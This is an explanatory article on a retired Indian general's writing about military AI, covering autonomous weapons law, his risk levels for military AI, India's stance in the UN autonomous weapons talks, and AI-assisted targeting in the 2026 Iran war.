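# Lt Gen R. S. Panwar's Future Wars website and its coverage of AI-enabled warfare

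## What is the Future Wars website, who writes it and who uses it?

Future Wars is a website of essays on military technology by Ravindra Singh Panwar, a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army. Panwar writes there about cyber operations, online propaganda and how armed forces organise for both, often in relation to China and Pakistan. He has also written papers for Indian research institutes on artificial intelligence (AI) in war, in which he argues that a ban on autonomous weapons would be a mistake, that states should grade military AI by risk, and that India's armed forces must change to adopt it.

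Panwar is an officer of the Corps of Signals, which runs the army's communications. *R S Panwar*, his author page at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA), a government-funded think tank in New Delhi, describes him as the corps's 57th Colonel Commandant, a largely ceremonial head. He held that post some time ago. The *Free Press Journal* reported in *Mhow* (2022) that another general became the 67th in January 2021. Panwar's last appointment was as Commandant of the Military College of Telecommunication Engineering at Mhow, in central India. The college trains army officers in cyber security and electronic warfare (jamming and intercepting an enemy's radio and radar), as Panwar (2018) explained in a memorial lecture, *Towards an Effective and Viable Information Warfare Structure*.

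Before that he commanded an electronic warfare brigade and two regional formations, according to the author's note to Panwar (2024), *Impact of Technology Enabled Cognitive Operations in Hybrid Warfare*. He holds a doctorate in computer science from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Since retiring, he has taken part in "Track 2" talks on the responsible use of military AI. These are unofficial meetings where experts and former officials from different countries discuss issues their governments may not yet be ready to negotiate.

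Panwar has both run military networks and studied computing, which is uncommon among writers on autonomous weapons. He also has a stake in some of what he recommends. In the 2018 lecture, for instance, he said his own corps was the only suitable place in the army for a new body of cyber specialists.

### From networks to autonomous weapons

Panwar wrote about networks before he turned to AI. In 2015 he published an article in the *Army War College Journal* on network-centric warfare, in which sensors, commanders and weapons share information over a common network. For example, when a drone crew spots a tank, the tank's position appears on the screens of every friendly unit nearby, and an artillery battery that cannot see the tank can fire at it. In 2016 he published an article on information operations and, in October, took part in a Carnegie panel on autonomy. In January 2018 he published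 a Future Wars series on cyberspace and, on 31 January, a comment on AI for IDSA.

These subjects share the idea of a revolution in military affairs, a change in technology and organisation large enough to alter how wars are fought. Panwar attributes the present revolution to information technology and forecasts that AI will bring the next one. In the IDSA comment, Panwar (2018), *Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, he wrote that AI and robotics had seen "decades of false starts" but now appeared to be at an inflection point, with advances big enough to bring on a new revolution.

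A model from the American air force officer John Boyd helps explain why someone who had studied networks would expect AI to matter so much. Boyd described combat as a cycle of four steps (observe, orient, decide, act), now known as the OODA loop. For example, when enemy guns open fire, a radar tracks the shells, a computer calculates where the guns must be, an officer decides whether to reply and with what, and a battery shoots. The side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. Networks shorten the gaps between the steps but mostly leave the judging to people, whereas AI can also take on some of the judging. If it only sorts the radar tracks or recommends a target, it is a decision support system, which is software that informs a commander and does not itself fire a weapon. AI might also choose the target and attack it.

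A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that can kill people and, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Most of the argument is about these two "critical functions", selecting and engaging targets, and writers commonly classify weapons by the role a person plays in them.

- With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. The crew of a remotely piloted drone, who release every missile themselves, are in the loop.
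- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. Warships carry a gun called Phalanx which, in its automatic mode, fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it.
- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody has a part once the weapon is active. Israel's Harpy, an explosive drone, circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it.

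These categories are an unreliable guide to how much control a human has. The sailor supervising a Phalanx may have only seconds to object, so the supervision can amount to very little. Whoever launches a Harpy has already chosen where it will search and for what kind of target, so a weapon that supposedly involves no human choice actually involves a good deal. Panwar's case against a ban relies heavily on such prior choices.

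### What the posts cover

Panwar cites seven Future Wars posts in the 2018 lecture and the 2024 paper, dated between January 2018 and April 2022. Both works are about information warfare, so the selection inevitably favours that subject, and the site may well have much more on autonomy than these seven posts suggest.

The earliest post belongs to the series "Cyberspace: The Fifth Dimension of Warfare". Panwar cites it for how cyberspace became a domain of warfare alongside land, sea, air and space. Within three months of the post, he was having doubts about the word "cyberspace". Stuxnet, the malware that attacked an Iranian nuclear facility, had reached a network with no connection to the internet, and he questioned whether such a network, or an isolated group of combat radios, was part of cyberspace. American officials were then debating whether to make the electromagnetic spectrum a sixth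 domain. Panwar pointed out that domain status brings a separate jurisdiction and a share of resources, and that psychological operations would be the only major part of information warfare without a domain if the spectrum became one. He suggested replacing "cyberspace" with "infospace", a single domain that would cover all of information warfare.

In 2024, Panwar cited an October 2021 post, "Grey Zone Operations in the Infospace Dimension: Imperatives for India" (the grey zone is the ground between peace and all-out conflict), as the source for dividing military information operations into three types by weapon and target. Electronic warfare directs electromagnetic energy at electronics, cyber operations direct malicious code at data and software, and cognitive operations direct messages at human minds.

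If infospace is a domain in its own right, the people who fight in it are combatants and no longer a support service. Panwar wanted Indian doctrine to put conflict there "at par" with conflict in the physical world. Aiyengar (2026), another retired lieutenant general and signals officer, argues similarly in his monograph *From Combat Support to Combat* that the Corps of Signals has turned from a support arm into a decisive fighting force.

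Two posts from October 2020, both headed "Cyber Influence Operations – A Battle of Wits and Bits", deal with what most people would call disinformation campaigns, though Panwar thinks that label is too narrow. In the 13 October post he separates two kinds of operation. Some use the internet only as a medium and need people who are good at constructing narratives. Others also need technical cyber expertise, and his example is Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of the 2018 scandal over Facebook data. The distinction affects whom a government should hire. In Panwar's view, influence work rests mainly on psychology, linguistics and other social sciences, while an attack on a power grid rests on engineering, and one organisation will not easily do both well.

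The post of 27 October sets out three dimensions for planning such operations. The first is how precisely the attacker picks an audience, which can be everybody, a social or demographic group, or individuals matched by psychological profile. The second is whether the intended effect is positive, distractive or negative. The third is the intensity of the conflict, from peace to full-blown war. Panwar expects the more technical methods to become more intrusive as the fighting escalates. His account of techniques and stratagems also draws on the post. In one, "hack, mix and release", an attacker steals restricted documents, adds falsehoods to some of them and publishes the mixture, so that the genuine material makes the forged material more credible. The attacker may also use bots to spread it.

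Two other posts are about organisation. One, from April 2020, is the third part of a series on information warfare structures for the Indian forces and covers other countries' structures. Panwar cites it on Pakistan, where he thinks an obscure think tank named Command Eleven plays a significant role in psychological operations. The other, from June 2020, is the second part of a series on China's Strategic Support Force, which then handled the Chinese military's space, cyber and electronic warfare. Panwar cites it for a list of the bodies that run Chinese influence operations, including the Communist Party's United Front Work Department and the Ministry of State Security. China dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024, so the series describes how things stood in 2020.

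The most recent of the seven, "Ukraine Conflict: Fascinating Operations in Cyberspace", dates from April 2022, about six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. Panwar cites it, along with reports from the Atlantic Council and the RAND Corporation, on what each side did in the information war. In his own summary, he treats the Western and Russian campaigns as the same kind of activity, with each side promoting its preferred account of who started the war. Many Western analysts would disagree that the two are equivalent.

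None of the seven titles mentions AI, but the 2024 paper itself discusses how AI changes influence operations. Panwar lists realistic fake images, audio and video; bots that mimic human users and make a view look more popular than it is; the analysis of personal data to find people who are easy to manipulate; and large language models that write the bots' posts. Some of the consequences he draws are directly military. A forged satellite image could mislead an enemy about where troops are. He also worries that when real and fake content look alike, rival states will find it harder to signal that they mean no harm, which makes miscalculation more likely. These mechanisms are plausible, but Panwar mostly lists them without estimating how large the effects would be.

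Some factual claims in the 2024 paper need checking against other sources. Panwar cites "Havana Syndrome", the unexplained illness among American and Canadian diplomats in Cuba, as an example of directed-energy weapons believed to be already in use. But in March 2023, most of the American intelligence agencies that had examined the cases judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible.

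### Who publishes Panwar, and who cites him

Panwar's main publisher is the United Service Institution of India (USI), a military research institute in New Delhi. He gave the 2018 lecture there on 4 April. USI printed an edited text in its journal that summer and issued the full text as an occasional paper. It also published his monograph on AI in military operations in 2018 and the paper on cognitive operations in 2024. IDSA published the January 2018 comment, and the Observer Research Foundation, another Delhi think tank, published a later essay on military AI.

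Panwar's work has appeared in at least one academic book. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and the Future of Warfare* (Routledge, 2024), edited by Kaushik Roy, covers several countries' forces. Chapter 9 is by Panwar and has the same title as the IDSA comment from six years earlier. His treatment of the subject was included well after the first round of debate, which is modestly in its favour.

These publications mainly show that editors thought the work worth printing. Citations by other writers would be better evidence that people use it, but the seven citations of Future Wars are all Panwar's own. They show that he sets out a classification at length on the site, then condenses it in a later paper for USI and refers readers back to the full version, but they don't show whether anyone follows the reference.

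The closest thing to an outside assessment comes from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The abstract of a PRIO publication on India's military AI debate lists the output of military research institutes, such as USI, among the "important sources" for tracing how the government and the armed forces have thought about the subject. It also mentions officers who write for professional journals. Panwar fits both descriptions, but the remark covers such writing as a whole and is not evidence of his own influence, still less his website's.

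USI, which published the monograph *Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, recommends it as a guide for "policymakers and military leaders". Future Wars is probably meant for the same readers, since many of its titles end in advice for India, but this is a guess without visitor figures or evidence that a staff college sets the posts as reading.

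## Why does Panwar oppose a ban on autonomous weapons?

Panwar opposes a ban for two main reasons. He argues that on many missions an autonomous weapon would be lawful, because a commander decides to kill before launching it. He also thinks a ban would fail, because nobody could check whether states were obeying it. He makes both arguments in Part I of his 2018 monograph for USI. However, he considers one of his own example missions illegal, and he later supported graded controls on military AI.

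### The legal case for a ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began pressing for a ban in April 2013. Campaigners want "meaningful human control": people must control both the choice of targets and the attack on them. Their legal case rests on three principles of international humanitarian law (the law governing how wars are fought), which Panwar summarised in his January 2018 comment for IDSA.

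Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. No formula can weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, so somebody has to make a value judgement. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, people in cases not covered by a treaty still have the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that letting a machine decide who dies violates both.

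A good enough machine could in principle meet the objections from distinction and proportionality. The Martens objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, because it concerns who makes the decision, not how well it is made.

Panwar concedes that machines will lack human moral judgement for decades. He wrote that before chatbots could discuss a proportionality problem at length, and people now disagree about how far off such judgement is. But his argument doesn't depend on when machines acquire it, because he needs to show only that on some missions the weapon has no moral judgement to make.

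### Three missions and "group select"

The monograph tests the legal objections against three missions. In one, a commander sends a swarm of armed drones into 100 square kilometres of desert to find and destroy enemy tanks. The drones locate the tanks and work out which drone attacks which tank. The commander has already chosen the tanks in that area as a group of targets before launch, which Panwar calls "group select". In Panwar's view, the commander makes the decision to kill and the swarm only carries it out.

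In another mission, a strike on an ammunition dump or a bridge, the commander has already picked out a single object, which leaves even less to the weapon. The weapon then resembles a cruise missile flying to stored coordinates, which few people want to ban for being autonomous.

In the remaining case, a commander sends a drone to kill terrorists meeting among civilians, and Panwar considers this unlawful. The commander can't judge distinction and proportionality in advance, because the terrorists may look like everyone around them and the number of bystanders depends on the moment of the strike. The drone would have to make these judgements itself, and Panwar has conceded that machines can't.

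The same drone could, in principle, fly all three missions. If Panwar is right, legality depends on how an army uses the weapon, and a ban meant to stop the unlawful mission would also stop the lawful ones. Campaigners can fairly reply that a rule about use relies on the army's restraint, and that an army with thousands of drones bought for the desert will be tempted to use them in a town.

### Does a decision made at launch still hold when the weapon strikes?

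Group select assumes that what the commander knew at launch is still true when the weapon attacks. How safe that assumption is depends largely on how much time passes in between. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip 500 metres wide. One drone would need two hours to search the 100 square kilometres, while twenty would need six minutes. So a swarm may be easier to justify than a single drone that loiters for hours.

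But even six minutes is long enough for a tank crew to climb out with their hands up. The law protects people who clearly surrender, and a drone that can recognise a tank may be unable to recognise a surrender. Panwar could answer that artillery shells can't recognise one either, but a gunner who sees a white flag can stop firing, whereas a commander who has lost contact with a swarm can't call it back.

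The arrival of civilians raises a similar problem. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This depends on someone being able to recognize the change. India has not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the rule binding on all states under customary law.

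People controlling a weapon can also fail here. In April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired a guided missile at a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia and hit a passenger train. NATO said the train had appeared too late for the crew to divert the missile. Human control did not save the passengers, so the fair comparison for autonomous weapons is with how people perform in practice. Still, the case shows how quickly a lawful target such as a bridge, one of Panwar's own examples, can become an unlawful one.

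Panwar's argument would be much stronger with limits on where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. Negotiators in Geneva discussed such limits in March 2025, covering types of target, duration, area and scale. India asked to put the words "where appropriate and feasible" before them, according to its *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025). That wording would make the limits optional, even though they keep a commander's decision valid.

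### Are the lawful missions typical?

Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign, calls scenarios like the desert battle "narrowly defined constructs". It worries that supporters of these weapons pick the few settings without civilians and argue as if all war were like that. Panwar replies that such missions will be the norm.

Panwar's reply mostly fits how autonomous weapons have been used so far, but it probably fits their future use less well. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, finds that armies have used them mainly against targets like missiles and military aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent. But Sari expects better sensors and machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places. Human Rights Watch goes further in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) and expects police forces to use the weapons too.

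The uses Panwar suggests for India also make the reply harder to accept. In the IDSA comment, he proposed robot sentries to stop terrorists infiltrating across the border, and autonomous armed drones for "conventional as well as sub-conventional scenarios". Sub-conventional conflict means insurgency and terrorism, where fighters often live among civilians, so a drone used there could easily end up in the one situation he considers unlawful. A sentry on an empty, fenced stretch of border would be closer to the desert case, but it would still have to distinguish infiltrators from civilians who had strayed into the area.

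### Autonomy without AI, and machines that learn

Panwar also doubts that a ban's scope could be defined. He argues that autonomy is a continuum and that a weapon can be highly autonomous without any AI. The Harpy, for example, only needs to recognise a radar's signal. A ban on weapons that select and engage targets by themselves would cover the Harpy, which armies have had for decades, but a ban limited to AI would not.

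Panwar is right that any line would be somewhat arbitrary, but such a line can still be useful, and the law often draws them across continua, as with speed limits. The more serious danger is that states will draw the line so that it covers almost no weapons. In the March 2025 talks India, which also called autonomy a continuum, wanted the term LAWS to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target with no human in or on the loop at any of those stages. That definition would exclude even a Phalanx in automatic mode, because a sailor supervises it.

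Another common fear is that a weapon that learns will behave in ways its makers did not foresee. Panwar thinks armies can keep learning systems predictable. One obvious method is to finish the training in the laboratory, test the result and then freeze it so that the weapon doesn't keep changing in the field. A frozen system will produce the same output for the same image every time, but nobody can test it on every image a battlefield might produce, so its output for an unfamiliar image may still be unexpected.

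Self-driving cars were Panwar's example of how fast machines were learning to cope with the real world. The monograph forecast them for 2020, and in the IDSA comment Panwar wrote that the market leaders were aiming for that year for cars that needed no human intervention. No such car was on general sale by the end of 2020. However, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona, that October, and by 2026 driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. The forecast was too early, and the technology arrived first in fleets limited to chosen areas.

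Those limits suit part of Panwar's argument, since a known stretch of desert is also a chosen area. But roads differ from a battlefield in another way. Other drivers make mistakes, but they want to avoid a crash, and road signs are designed to be read. An enemy tries to make the machine fail, so a good safety record in traffic is very little evidence of how a swarm would handle decoys or disguises. In 1999, Serbian forces put out dummy tanks to draw NATO's bombs and fooled human pilots. A swarm that wastes its drones on dummies loses only a battle, but if an enemy disguises its tanks as civilian lorries, a swarm that adapts by attacking lorries endangers everyone on the road.

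### The "decide" step and the problem of checking

Panwar's other main argument is about enforcement. He adds a "decide" step between "select" and "engage", where a human can approve the attack. A drone with this step finds a tank, reports it and waits for a decision. On the terrorist mission, this step could return the hardest judgements to a person, if they had a clear view and enough time.

Panwar says that removing the approval step is technically trivial. A weapon that already finds its own targets and steers itself to them needs only a small software change to attack without permission. Outsiders would also find the change almost impossible to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs permission to attack and one that doesn't may have the same airframe, sensors and warhead, and a government could load the other software after the inspectors had gone home. Panwar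 concludes that a ban would fail, and had already predicted in the IDSA comment that the major countries would continue their research whatever convention the UN adopted.

The technical point is convincing, with one qualification. Removing the request for permission is easy, but the weapon then goes without a human to catch any errors, so an army that cared about hitting the right targets would have to test it again. Armies also have a strong motive to remove the request, because human approval during flight needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. The drone must then either abandon the attack or continue without approval.

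It is less clear that a ban nobody can verify must fail. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. But states have largely kept to a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which also has no inspectors. Armies perhaps gave these lasers up easily because they had little use for them. Autonomous weapons are far more useful, so Panwar's pessimism is reasonable, but it depends on how much states want the weapons as well as on how easily they could cheat.

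The same argument also counts against promises to keep a human in the loop. If outsiders can't tell whether the decide step is present, a rival has no more reason to believe a government that promises to keep a human in the loop than one that signs a ban. India's *High Level Segment on 24 Feb 2026* (2026) contains a promise that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Pakistan and China have no obvious way to check it. Such a promise can still do some good at home, where a government can inspect its own software and punish an officer who tampers with it, but a ban would give it the same powers over its own forces. The difficulty of checking therefore doesn't favour Panwar's alternative over a ban.

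### The UN talks and India's position in late 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, and an Indian ambassador, Amandeep Gill, chaired its first meeting in November 2017.

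On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on a set of "elements of an instrument", but did not settle whether the instrument would be a treaty. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the elements a few days later at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirm that humanitarian law applies to it, and require control and human judgement so that its use complies with the law. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise this judgement and control "directly or indirectly". The word "indirectly" seems to leave room for something like group select.

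At the meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France listed subjects that still needed work, including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Such limits matter to Panwar's case because a commander can hardly be said to have chosen the targets if the weapon can change the search area.

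India's stated view is close to Panwar's on several points. India (2025) told the group that September that human judgement and control need not mean continuous human involvement, and that decisions made during design, programming and mission planning should be able to satisfy the requirement. This is very nearly group select, extended to include programmers' decisions. The similarity may be a coincidence, since several governments with advanced weapons have reasons to argue this way and the statement doesn't mention Panwar. India's *UNSG Submission* on military AI, from the same year, asks states to regulate the technology's applications and use, but not the technology itself. It also supports the view that AI could improve compliance with humanitarian law. Panwar's IDSA comment had suggested this too, when it reported the argument that machines don't panic or fear for their lives.

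In March 2025 India did support one prohibition, on the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The terrorist mission Panwar describes would presumably fall under it. But humanitarian law already forbids unlawful attacks, so the prohibition adds little unless states agree on which weapons and missions it covers.

India's opposition to UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has softened. It voted against the first General Assembly resolution in 2023. In 2025 it voted for a new one and thanked the sponsors for accommodating Indian concerns, though it abstained on a paragraph about human rights law (India, 2025). In June 2026 its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", as NDTV reported. Singh also warned that separate groups of states might write competing rules.

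At the September 2026 meeting, India called the agreed elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked the coming Review Conference to endorse them, according to the United Nations transcript. For the next stage, India wanted the group to have enough time to continue deliberating, while Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States also wanted more work on how existing law applies, probably over several years.

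Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned just before the conference that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the conference required consensus, so a majority was not enough. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that on 21 November the parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, having dropped the word "negotiate" after some countries objected. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree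 to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak wording to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The agreement does not settle whether the eventual rules will be legally binding.

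## How does Panwar sort military AI systems by risk?

Panwar sorts military AI into five levels by the harm a system could do if it went wrong, and he wants stricter rules for the more dangerous levels. He wants a complete ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, which are at the top, and hardly any special rules for logistics software, which is at the bottom. Software that helps a commander choose targets is fourth from the top, below every kind of weapon, but the 2026 war in Iran gives good reason to doubt that ranking.

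His 2018 monograph used a simpler scheme of five classes, from non-lethal, defensive systems to "lethal, offensive and ethical" ones. A system's class depended on whether it could kill, whether it was for attack or defence, and whether it had to make moral judgements. A robot that defuses roadside bombs would belong at the non-lethal, defensive end. A border sentry that can shoot is lethal but defensive. The anti-tank swarm is lethal and offensive, but in Panwar's view it raised no humanitarian concern, because the commander had already chosen the tanks. A machine that hunts terrorists among civilians, and has to tell them apart, would fit the last class. A targeting aid has no obvious place in the scheme, since it doesn't attack or defend anything itself.

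### The five levels

The newer scheme comes from Panwar's essay "AI and the Rise of Autonomous Weapons", published in the edited collection *Future Warfare and Technology* (Rajagopalan, 2022). The essay first explains how AI can fail. Besides the dangers of learning in the field and meeting unfamiliar cases, a system may learn the wrong thing from bad data or from data an enemy has tampered with. Even the developers often can't explain how a neural network gets from input to output. People may also trust a machine's answer without checking it, a habit called automation bias. Software that only gives advice can fail in all these ways too, so the scheme covers it along with weapons.

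- Level 1, unacceptable risk: autonomous nuclear weapons.
- Level 2, high risk: swarms and fully autonomous weapons.
- Level 3, medium risk: defensive weapons, and semi-autonomous weapons that need a person to approve each attack.
- Level 4, trust requirement: decision support systems for critical choices, such as where to deploy forces.
- Level 5, negligible risk: maintenance and logistics software.

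To build such a scheme, its designers group military systems into categories, define the levels of risk, assign each category to a level and attach controls to each level. The Phalanx gun, for example, falls under defensive weapons. That category is assigned to level 3, so the gun must pass any tests level 3 requires.

Panwar wants different controls for different systems because no single set would suit them all. Rules strict enough for a nuclear-armed underwater drone would overburden a program that predicts when lorries need new brakes, and rules suited to that program would let through a badly tested swarm. His controls range from a complete ban to closer review, more testing and evaluation, and oversight once a system is in use. He also suggests requiring explainable AI for some systems, meaning methods that show people why a system produced a particular output.

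Panwar has since argued that applying strict controls to every system would delay low-risk ones and leave less effort for the dangerous ones. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets common requirements for all of them and adds senior approval for the riskier ones. Panwar hasn't yet specified his own controls in that much detail. This is a serious gap, because the difference between "high" and "medium" risk means little until an army knows what extra tests a high-risk weapon must pass.

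### Where the sorting gets difficult

In a later, fuller version of the scheme, Panwar grades weapons on five features: how the sensors, decision-makers and shooters are connected, how autonomous the weapon is, what it targets, whether it is offensive or purely defensive, and whether it is nuclear. The first three features have three values each and the other two have two, which makes 108 combinations. Panwar reduces these to ten classes with a few rules of thumb. A fully autonomous weapon is normally high risk, but it goes up a level if it is nuclear or designed to target people, and down a level if it is purely defensive.

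For the first feature, he draws on a September 2017 Future Wars post about network-centric warfare. When a single fully autonomous vehicle finds, chooses and attacks the target, he rates the whole vehicle as high risk. In a network, he rates only the part that decides to attack as high risk, and he rates the sensors and guns as medium risk.

Panwar's rules conflict over South Korea's SGR-A1 border sentry. He gives it as an example of a purely defensive weapon, which would make it medium risk. But a sentry that shoots infiltrators without human approval is also an autonomous weapon that targets people, and the fuller version of his scheme puts those at level 1. Panwar doesn't say which rule takes precedence. If a soldier has to approve each shot, the sentry is semi-autonomous and clearly belongs at level 3.

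The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, raises a similar difficulty. A UN report said it had autonomously hunted fighters in Libya in 2020, though the manufacturer denies that it can. In his essay in Rajagopalan's volume, Panwar wrote that, if the report was accurate, the Kargu-2 was perhaps the only autonomous weapon in service that specifically seeks out people. Yet in the fuller version he rates it as high risk rather than unacceptable, because he leaves aside disputed reports that it can recognise faces. By his own definition, hunting enemy soldiers as a group would put it at level 1 even without face recognition.

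Panwar admits that only a weapon's developer or user may know its true level of autonomy. He had raised much the same objection to a ban, and it applies equally to a treaty based on his levels. He answers that responsible armies have their own reasons to follow the scheme, since no commander wants a weapon that might hit friendly troops. That is a good reason to make weapons reliable, but a user who doesn't care about civilians can still kill them with a reliable weapon.

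### What changed after 2018

Panwar now puts the anti-tank swarm at level 2, mainly because many drones reacting to one another can behave in ways that nobody could predict from a single drone. In 2018 he mostly asked who makes the decision to kill, whereas the newer scheme is about what happens if the machine malfunctions. The two views are compatible because a lawful attack can still be risky. Level 2 weapons remain permitted, and Panwar hasn't withdrawn his argument that the commander makes the decision to kill.

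He has, however, tightened the idea of group select. In the fuller version, he calls for limits on time and area when a commander describes the targets, and he rejects "any enemy tank" across a whole battlefield or country because it gives a machine too much leeway. These limits largely address the worry that a decision made at launch will be out of date when the weapon strikes. Panwar also counts a weapon that a person only supervises as fully autonomous, because supervision is difficult in a fast battle. This is stricter than the definition his own government proposed in 2025, which would exclude such weapons.

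Panwar's position on bans has moved further, and is now much closer to the campaigners' than it was in 2018. The 2022 essay says states must not develop autonomous nuclear weapons, and it ends with the hope that responsible national conduct will eventually lead to "a binding international instrument on LAWS". The fuller version would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that keep learning in the field. These two additions closely match prohibitions the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021.

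He still opposes a ban on all autonomous weapons, and the 2022 essay calls it futile to expect the great powers to give up the military use of AI. It also proposes that countries restrain themselves first and agree on a treaty later, whereas campaigners want a treaty to bring about that restraint. Panwar doesn't explain how anyone would check compliance with his narrower bans, even though a software change could make an anti-tank drone target people.

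### Shanahan's version and where the scheme came from

The 2022 essay credits the five-level model to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a conflict mediation organisation in Geneva, which was still developing it at the time. But in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2024), Jack Shanahan, a retired American air force general, proposes a very similar five-tier hierarchy and says he based it on "an original model" by Panwar. Experts from several countries had refined the model in Track 2 talks that both men attended. The two men and three colleagues presented it at a summit on military AI hosted by the Netherlands in February 2023.

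So the similarity between the two hierarchies isn't independent evidence that the ranking is right. It does show that Panwar's ideas have had some influence abroad, which his citations of his own website could not show.

The exact role of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue is harder to establish. Its *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems* came out of two years of consultation among Chinese, American and other experts. It describes the participants' backgrounds in almost the same words as Shanahan uses for his talks, which suggests that the meetings were the same or overlapped. But it says the international delegation came from Europe and Latin America, which seems to exclude Panwar, an Indian general. Most likely, Panwar drafted the model and a wider group worked on it, with some involvement from the Centre.

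Shanahan's top tier is more permissive than the one in Panwar's fuller version. Its main example is AI that replaces human judgement in launching nuclear weapons. Shanahan thinks weapons that learn in the field could also belong there. He would normally place other lethal autonomous weapons in the permitted tiers, and he doesn't single out those that hunt people. He allows for bans for a set period.

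Shanahan adds other factors, such as whether an attack's effects are reversible and how urgent the military need is. Context does affect risk, but including urgency is dangerous because a commander who badly wants a weapon can always claim the need is urgent. Shanahan also suggests that armies might tolerate more risk in critical decision support than in weapons.

### Is targeting software really less risky than a weapon?

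Panwar deserves credit for including decision support. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) notes that, until recently, international talks on military AI were largely confined to autonomous weapons. The UN held its first informal exchange on military AI more broadly in June 2026, almost four years after his essay.

Both hierarchies put decision support below weapons because a person stands between the software's advice and the attack. This is sensible if the person has the time and information to catch mistakes. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, together with Anthropic's Claude language model, to find and prioritise targets. *The First AI War* (Pradhan, 2026) reports almost 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds.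 Checking a target could take longer than that, because staff can check many at once and planners had probably prepared some before the war. But Pradhan concludes that the pace left operators little time to verify the software's output. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project that Shanahan founded and led, so he knows such software better than most people but also has a stake in its reputation.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard facility. Pradhan puts the casualties at more than 170, most of them children under 12, and thinks the targeting software probably failed to recognise the school as a separate building because the intelligence dated from 2016.

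An Al Jazeera investigation that Pradhan cites concluded instead that the targeting of the school was likely "deliberate". Even if old intelligence was the cause, planners can make such a mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners identified the wrong building, and databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address.

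Minab therefore can't prove that targeting software is more dangerous than a weapon, but it does show how the ranking could mislead. Investigators reportedly identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which would be medium risk at most on Panwar's scale because people choose its target before launch. The software would be at level 4. Neither would count as high risk, even though one faulty record in a shared database can send any number of accurate missiles to the wrong place. A single swarm searching the desert has far fewer chances to kill civilians.

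Panwar's levels also leave out the risk of accidental escalation. They grade systems by the risk of breaking humanitarian law and of failing in battle. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) warns that military AI, including decision support, makes rival states more likely to misread each other and escalate by accident. Software that wrongly reported an enemy preparing to attack could help start a war without breaking humanitarian law or failing in battle.

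Panwar can reply that he never meant to class level 4 as safe. The essay in Rajagopalan's volume requires critical decision support to be trustworthy and suggests using explainable AI. The fuller version adds that these methods are still immature, so commanders need training to trust the software neither too much nor too little. These precautions are sound, and an army that followed them might have noticed that its information about Minab was ten years old. But an explanation of why the software chose a building won't help if it omits the age of the data or if nobody has time to read it. Level 4 would also need rules on how recent the intelligence must be and how many targets one person may approve in an hour. At the pace of the Iran campaign, controls on the software that supplies the targets should probably be at least as strict as those on the missiles.

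## What does Panwar want India's armed forces to change?

Panwar wants the armed forces to work out how they would fight with AI before they buy it, and to take over the government laboratories that develop their weapons. He also wants trained people to stay with a project until it ends. India has since created AI bodies, written an AI policy for all three services and brought in a private AI company. But the laboratories are still outside the services' control, and trained people still don't seem to be kept on projects until they end.

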